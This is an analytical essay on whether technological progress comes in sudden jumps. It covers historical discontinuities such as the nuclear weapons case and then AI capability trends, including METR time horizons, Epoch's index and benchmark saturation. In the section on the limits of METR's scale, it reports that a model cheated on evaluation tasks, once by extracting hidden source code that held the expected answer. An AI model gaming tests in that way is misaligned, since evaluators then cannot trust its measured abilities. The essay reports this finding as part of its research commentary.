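For a measure that rises by a fixed amount each year, the researchers divided the gain by that amount and subtracted the years elapsed since the previous record. In AI Impacts' example, the record is 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new development reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Under this method, delayed progress does not count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then advances by a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

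The result depends on both the size of the advance and the speed of the old trend. A sixteenfold gain represents 400 years of progress if the measure had been doubling once a century, but only four years if it had been doubling every year. On the faster trend, performance would have to rise about a thousandfold to equal ten years of progress, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ to equal a hundred. Large discontinuities are therefore much easier to find in slow fields, such as shipbuilding, than in fast ones, such as computing.

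AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years and large if it was at least 100. A researcher also judged whether each one was *robust*, meaning the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

### The 2020 results

Grace reported the results in April 2020. The project's main page lists 38 trends, while her post gives both 37 and 38. Ten events caused large robust discontinuities, and five caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 departed by at least ten years from the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to be sure of the departure.

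These are the ten large robust cases:

| Year | Event | Measure | Discontinuity, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
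| 1919 | Non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium superconductor | Maximum temperature | 140 |

Some of these advances had little practical value at first. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high to hit Paris from about 75 miles away, but the shells were small and inaccurate. Grace suggested such a gun might have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

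The jump in speed that came with the intercontinental missile was a threshold effect. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already moving very fast. Grace estimated that even the shortest Atlantic crossing required about 7,000 knots. A rocket with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft. Anyone who had noticed that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted the jump.

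Discontinuities were more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Only three trends came close to measuring overall value, and none of them had a discontinuity, though they were also the hardest to measure. For AI, this is some reason to expect more jumps in scores on particular tests than in general usefulness.

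Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace inferred that people who see a jump should expect further fast progress afterwards, though she said this was a quick observation that needed checking.

Some of the overlap may come from the way AI Impacts measured discontinuities. Suppose a measure grows by 1 per cent a year and then starts growing by 20 per cent a year. If there is one reading every ten years, the first reading after the change will be 6.2 times the previous one. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 183 years instead of ten, so the calculation gives a discontinuity of 173 years even though only the growth rate changed.

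### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half to about twice the power of TNT by weight. The 1945 Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. On these rounded figures, power had been doubling every 500 years and then doubled about eleven times at once, equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about seven thousand years, or more than three thousand if the earlier trend is extended differently.

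Christiano accepts this case in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, arguing that the evidence for a discontinuity is much stronger than for any other technology because physics left little room for gradual progress. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons release vastly more concentrated energy from inside the atomic nucleus, and no other source fills the gap between the two. Engineers also could not begin with a cheap, weak bomb, because a nuclear chain reaction requires a minimum quantity of uranium or plutonium, the *critical mass*.

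Yudkowsky has compared AI with a nuclear chain reaction, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this is a different jump from the 1945 increase in explosive power. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes an average of 0.99 more, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 23,000 after a thousand rounds. If each causes 1.01, it grows to 21,000 times its original size. A little extra uranium can therefore turn an inactive pile into a very active one. Yudkowsky's comparison is about AI systems reaching a similar point, after which each improvement leads to more than one other. The 1945 jump is not evidence for this, since it came from the amount of energy in the nucleus.

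The atomic bomb probably did not abruptly change the cost of explosive power in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost $335 million to make, in 2014 prices, and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 when the cost of developing the bomb is included. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. However, this comparison favours conventional explosives because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

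AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a possible reason for the difference between power and cost. People search hardest for improvements in the measures they care about most, and they usually find many small ones. If so, cost should progress more smoothly than explosive power per unit of weight.

Military advantage also took time to develop. Christiano estimated that it took about four years to make nuclear weapons and another four for them to far surpass conventional explosives. By 1950 the United States had more than a hundred nuclear weapons, and he thought they could do the same damage as conventional bombing for about a tenth of the cost.

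He also thought that a four-year lead would have let one country dominate the others. The United States had such a lead, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Readers of his post replied that the United States had few usable bombs for much of that time, and that its slow bombers might not have got past Soviet fighters. One added that AI could spread much faster, because software is easy to copy.

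The physics may not explain the whole jump, because spending rose sharply at the same time. In another post, Grace (2015) notes that physicists mostly considered a bomb plausible only from about 1939, and that the American government was spending huge sums on it within a few years. She suggests that the prospect of a large jump might have attracted the money, since there was little point in spending small amounts on a bomb that needed an enormous investment.

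### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a British engineer, designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. At its launch in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lacked a long record of civilian ship sizes, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. This seems reasonable, because the largest civilian ship of 1855 was only slightly bigger than these warships.

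If warships had grown by a constant percentage each year, the *Great Eastern* would have been 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. But the percentage had been rising, so the record is better fitted by a *hyperbola*, a curve that grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a particular date. AI Impacts found that 1/*tonnage*³ fell by about the same amount every year. The largest warship had a tonnage of 2,530 in 1804 and 3,759 in 1852. A straight line through the two values of 1/*tonnage*³ reaches zero in about 1873, when the predicted ship would be infinitely large. Using more of the data, AI Impacts puts that date at about 1869.

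On this hyperbolic curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in weight. These low figures do not make the ship ordinary, because a curve that predicts an infinitely large ship in 1869 cannot put any ship of 1858 more than eleven years ahead. The curve would also have predicted later ships very badly, since shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger. Still, the comparison shows that the 400-year figure depends on assuming constant percentage growth.

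In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere independently studied the ship and measured how long other builders took to catch up. No ship was longer until 1899, so he estimated a discontinuity of about 40 years. This method does not require choosing a curve, but it only works in hindsight.

Sempere's figures for the fastest journey around the world show the same problem with extrapolation. An aircraft set a record in 1931 that was 11 years ahead of trend if journey times had been falling by a fixed number of days each year, but about 40 years ahead if they had been falling by a fixed percentage.

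The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and after years of losses its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the Atlantic cable of 1866. One person's ambition may therefore produce a jump in what engineers can build, even without demand for the result.

### How likely is a jump?

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and even offered a reward for suggestions, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends are discontinuous. Four of the ten large cases concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent pieces of evidence. The count could also be too low, because the researchers did not examine every trend's full history and may have missed jumps.

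Even if the figures are right, they give very different answers about AI:

| Share of | Large robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| Years in an average trend | About 0.1% |
| New data points | About 1.4% |
| Total progress | About 14% |

If a trend has a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump each year, its chance of one over twenty years is only about 2 per cent. But forecasters often want to know whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, during a large jump. The chance of that is about 14 per cent, because large jumps cover a lot of progress at once.

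Both figures can describe the same history. Suppose a measure gains 1,000 points over 1,000 years, 860 of them gradually and 140 in a single day. A randomly chosen year has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing the jump, while a randomly chosen point has a 14 per cent chance of being part of it.

The right figure for AI depends on what causes jumps. If jumps happen at a constant rate over time, the yearly figure is more useful. If they happen at a constant rate per unit of research or progress, the yearly figure is probably too low, because AI research now moves much faster than shipbuilding did. AI Impacts' data do not show which assumption is more accurate.

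A jump that matters in AI might also be too small for this count. If a measure doubles every year, a sudden gain of four years' progress makes it sixteen times as high, but to jump a hundred years ahead it would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30.

Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still uncommon. She had previously taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed. The researchers later found several where they had not particularly expected them.

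### Farmer and Lafond's error bands

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how far the costs of 53 technologies usually strayed from their past trends, and used the results to calculate how wrong a forecast was likely to be.

They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a *random walk with drift*:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + a random shock.

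Here *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change. Each forecast starts from the latest cost, and nothing pulls the cost back to its old trend after an unusually good or bad year. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *σ* and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past changes, the typical error after *τ* years is

*σ* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from mistakes in the estimated drift. Suppose a product costs 100, its cost has been falling by about 10 per cent a year for twenty years, and *σ* is 0.15. The forecasts are then as follows:

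| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78–106 |
| 10 | 37 | 21–66 |
| 20 | 14 | 5–35 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from many points in the past, using only the data available at each point, and comparing them with what happened. Once they allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next, errors grew over time roughly as the model predicted. This adjustment makes the forecast ranges wider than in the simple version above.

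The method is useful for ordinary uncertainty, but it does not handle sudden jumps well. In the example, a halving of cost within one year would be about four standard deviations from the expected change. If the shocks follow a bell curve, that should happen about once in 25,000 years.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes progress look too smooth, just as AI Impacts' choice makes it look too discontinuous. Farmer and Lafond needed technologies that already had cost records and had improved over time. Their data could show a product becoming cheaper, but not when a new kind of product overtook it, as aircraft overtook ships on the Atlantic. A forecaster could use their error bands to predict the price of a calculation, for example, but would have to estimate separately the chance that a new kind of AI system breaks the trend.

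## 2012–2026: Jumps and trends in AI capability

Since 2021, broad measures of AI capability have shown no clear jump equal to much more than a year's progress, but since 2024 they have risen about twice as fast as before. Progress looks far more abrupt on individual tests, where some scores went from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year. The two patterns are compatible because steady improvement barely raises the score on a very hard test until a system is nearly good enough to pass it.

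### AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, research teams wrote programs to label photographs. A program could give each picture five labels and was marked correct if one of them was right. The best program mislabelled about 28 per cent of the pictures in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, which mislabelled only 16.4 per cent, while every rival mislabelled at least 25 per cent.

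AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on which trend is assumed. The error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points that year, compared with 2.4 the year before, which is nearly four years of progress in one. AlexNet was therefore about three years ahead if the error rate normally falls by a fixed number of points each year, four if it falls by a fixed percentage, and six if the number of pictures per mistake rises by a fixed amount. There are only two earlier readings, too few to determine which trend is right.

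Progress also became faster after AlexNet. The winning error rate fell to 3.6 per cent by 2015, halving about every sixteen months. At the pace of 2010–2011, one halving would have taken nearly eight years. AlexNet therefore looks like a small jump at the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person at this task, but only three more to match a trained one.

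Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but they needed a very large set of labelled images to learn from. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years on ImageNet while colleagues doubted that so much data would help. The dataset attracted little attention until AlexNet. In Rosenberg's terms, ImageNet was a complementary technology for neural networks.

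### Emergent abilities and the twenty-step task

*Language models* are neural networks trained to predict text, and developers improve them partly by making them larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could rarely add three-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. If many abilities are emergent, a developer may not know what its next model will be able to do.

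Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often created the jump. A sum with one wrong digit usually scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer. When they gave credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. More than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

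For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes the task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. The table assumes that the error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Under 0.01% |
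| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

Because of a threshold effect, someone who tested only complete tasks would see almost no progress for a year and then a rapid rise, even though the model improved at the same proportional rate throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that many apparent jumps did not reflect jumps in the underlying skill, though they did not claim that real jumps were impossible. Usefulness can still jump, because a nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs the correct one. The smooth measure helps a forecaster only if someone chooses it in advance and knows what level makes the whole task possible.

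### Epoch's index and the change in 2024

AI systems usually reach the top of a test within one to three years, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so no single test can show a long trend. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests by jointly estimating each system's ability and each test's difficulty. A system gets a high score for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable systems do badly on it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150.

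For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI analyzed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward. The data are consistent with a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines, as Nordhaus did for computing, so its analysis could not detect a jump.

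Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also allowed for a jump. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the first three, two separate lines predicted best, one for *reasoning models* and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

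A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train these models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of such tasks. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not trained for, or because Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

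Epoch's first study dates the break to five months before o1-preview came out. This may be because the two trend lines were forced to meet. If the record jumped in the autumn of 2024 and then rose faster, two connected lines fit best when they bend before the jump.

The jump was small by the standards of AI Impacts' historical cases. The record stood at 132.3 in May 2024, and the full version of o1 raised it to 142.3 in December. At the old rate, that ten-point gain would have taken a little over fourteen months instead of seven, so the first reasoning models put the record seven or eight months ahead of trend. Each score is uncertain by several points, so this figure is rough. The lasting change in growth rate mattered more, and by the end of 2025 it had roughly doubled the lead.

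The size of a point on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, so a rise that is twice as fast does not prove that capability improved twice as fast. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

### METR's time horizons

The non-profit research group METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret: the time a task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier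 AI Models* explains, the horizon reflects how hard a task is for a person. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

The table compares the index with time horizons on METR's original set of tasks.

| System | Released | Epoch's index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
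| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The 2025 paper found that the best systems' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 in January and calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. The record therefore shows a change in growth rate.

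The two measures differ on individual systems. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the index rose by twelve points while the horizon only doubled. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon of GPT-5 but the same index score. Their long-run rates agree, however. The technology writer Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five index points have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven months if the index rises 8.3 points a year, and about every four months if it rises 15.5. This agreement is only modest support, since both series measure many of the same systems on similar kinds of work.

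The AI critic Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people who rely on a system usually need better than an even chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon but has little effect on the growth trend, since METR finds that 80% horizons have grown at a very similar rate to 50% horizons.

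The gap between the two horizons also shows a limit of the twenty-step calculation. Suppose a system has the same small risk *h* of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of *L* minutes is then *e*^(−*hL*), and

50% horizon / 80% horizon = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1.

For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11, so accumulated slips cannot be the whole explanation. Some tasks are beyond a system, however short they are. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

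### The end of METR's scale

METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until late 2026. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact.

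Two other problems affect recent horizon estimates. In March, METR (2026) estimated that uncertainty about how long people need for each task could be inflating the best systems' 50% horizons. Using one method, it estimated a reduction of about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, on one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

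Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so METR could not measure how far it had advanced on that measure. The 80% horizon is more informative because it was still well within the test's range. It rose from 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 to about four hours, on Naam's reading of METR's chart. That is nearly two doublings in two months, which would have taken about seven months at one doubling every four months, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

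This may have been a temporary lead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic achieved it by training a larger model than usual. If so, later models could return to the old trend as computing power goes back to growing at its normal rate, much as the *Great Eastern* was not followed by a run of ever larger ships.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can grade all of them and that none involves dealing with other agents. The horizon also varies greatly between fields, and METR (2026) puts it 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of only about nine minutes for real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of this gap is expected, because METR's human testers were new to each task, and an expert who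 knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Naam also argues that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, which would mean that the two differ in growth rate as well as level.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on some newer tests rose much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent around the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

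That last figure comes from the standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the puzzles) that the foundation uses to compare models under the same conditions. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information the model keeps in view during a long game. The change of harness added 37 points, more than the 32 points gained between July and September. A chart that combined the two results would make the change of harness look like a jump in the model's capability.

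FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

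Epoch's statistical method shows why a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly finished without any break in the trend. In its mathematics index, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance rises with ability. Consider an invented test whose questions all have a difficulty of 158 and an *a* of 0.35. A system with an ability of 149 would score 4 per cent, one at 158 would score 50 per cent, and one at 167 would score 96 per cent. If ability rises steadily by 15.5 points a year, the whole climb takes fourteen months.

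GPT-6 Astra's actual score on Epoch's index was 167, 17 points above the score of GPT-5, which was released about thirteen months earlier. That is roughly 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are therefore probably mostly threshold effects. People who design tests choose problems that current systems fail, so a new test usually starts near the bottom of this curve. Still, an index that averages many tests could hide a real jump in one ability, and developers may have worked especially hard on these two tests. Three ARC-AGI-3 results in six months are too few to establish the shape of progress on that test.

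### The limits of extrapolation

A steadily rising index also doesn't show which tasks AI will learn next. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but fails for tasks it can hardly do at all. He reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. The table does not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, the abilities people found most striking nine years later.

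Erdil thinks economists have repeated this mistake with each generation of AI. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify the rules for it. Neural networks then learned tasks that nobody had written rules for. Later writers described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before it began producing essays and pictures.

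His alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible with a known amount of computing. He estimates that developers already have as much computing power as a person uses in a lifetime and, for most tasks, as much data, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Developers have already used about 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and evolution sets an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ on the total needed to find such an algorithm. He assumes that this total is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten in between. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, or 16 to 20 per cent. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers the true chance significantly higher because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

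The result depends on an assumption that nobody can check, and it would change greatly if the probability were spread differently. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his replacement for it. The March 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 were almost no help in predicting what would happen by September. Epoch's index predicted the general pace of progress in that period, but nobody could have used it to predict that these particular puzzles would soon be solved.

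### Readings since October 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, was METR's first major update since the spring. It added much longer tasks and tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks whose results a computer could not check. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. If Erdil is right, this score of zero is little help in predicting how soon models will design useful ones.

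The latest figures for the index mostly continue the 2024 trend. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

Anthropic's models may be an exception. METR examined the company's internal data and found that its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that much of Anthropic's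 public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would not make the overall record rise faster.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in growth rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

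## 2015–2026: Unanticipated problems and the spread of AI in use

Hundreds of millions of people started using AI chatbots within three years, but in 2026 only about a fifth of American firms said they used AI. Where AI helped people do more work, final output often rose much less. The delay comes partly from unexpected problems of the kind Rosenberg described, and partly from the time organisations need to change how they work. In 2026 unexpected problems also began to interrupt the development of AI.

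### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, is the best-known recent case for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread in much the same way as earlier general purpose technologies, not that its effects will be small.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use them, and organisations and laws then adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. An advance in methods has little economic effect until the other stages follow, and each stage has its own speed limit.

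Safety is one limit on the spread of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about fifty uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

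Habits are another limit. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study that reported these figures estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people produced about a quarter more per hour while using AI, and no more than usual the rest of the time.

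AI systems also need to learn from mistakes in real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing games did no harm. A system that books travel or handles complaints cannot practise so freely, since its mistakes cost someone money. Much of the knowledge it needs is also unwritten and held inside particular organisations.

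These limits would remain even if AI methods improved very rapidly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan told readers that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change their view of the argument. Therefore, only figures on adoption and its effects could be evidence against the argument, not the rapid rise in test scores since 2024.

### Cautious hospitals and bold doctors

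AI Futures, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that they had looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a prediction tool has to hold meetings, pay for installation and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone.

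The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. AI Futures mentions a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The questions differed, so both figures may be accurate. Neither figure measures how much AI changed patients' treatment.

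AI Futures is probably right that a general system needs less preparation than older software, but the benefits of private use by employees are limited. For example, a doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital will not treat many more patients until it changes who does what.

A different objection is that AI might learn to do real work without much practice at it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads Kapoor and Narayanan as saying that each round of progress must wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. It also reports the counter-argument that a system exceptionally skilled at programming, for example, might have general abilities that let it learn other jobs quickly.

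In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan agreed that it would count against his position if systems trained on games and simulations could also do open-ended tasks. When Cotra described an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell, he said that it would be "super convincing". His position is easier to test than most arguments from history because he named the evidence in advance.

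Cotra also pointed out that the most cautious users determine when AI will have replaced every job, but one reckless or malicious user is enough for it to cause serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change, and they want governments to strengthen defences against misuse. Their case for slow change is therefore much stronger for productivity than for danger. The forum post *ai is not normal technology* argues that even for productivity, gradual early effects would not prove that later ones will be gradual too.

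### Driverless cars

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of slow learning is the driverless car, which took more than two decades to develop. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure this didn't happen. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

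Urmson was nearly right about the first commercial use. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about a year after his date. He was wrong about how quickly driverless cars would spread, because most American teenagers still needed a licence in 2026.

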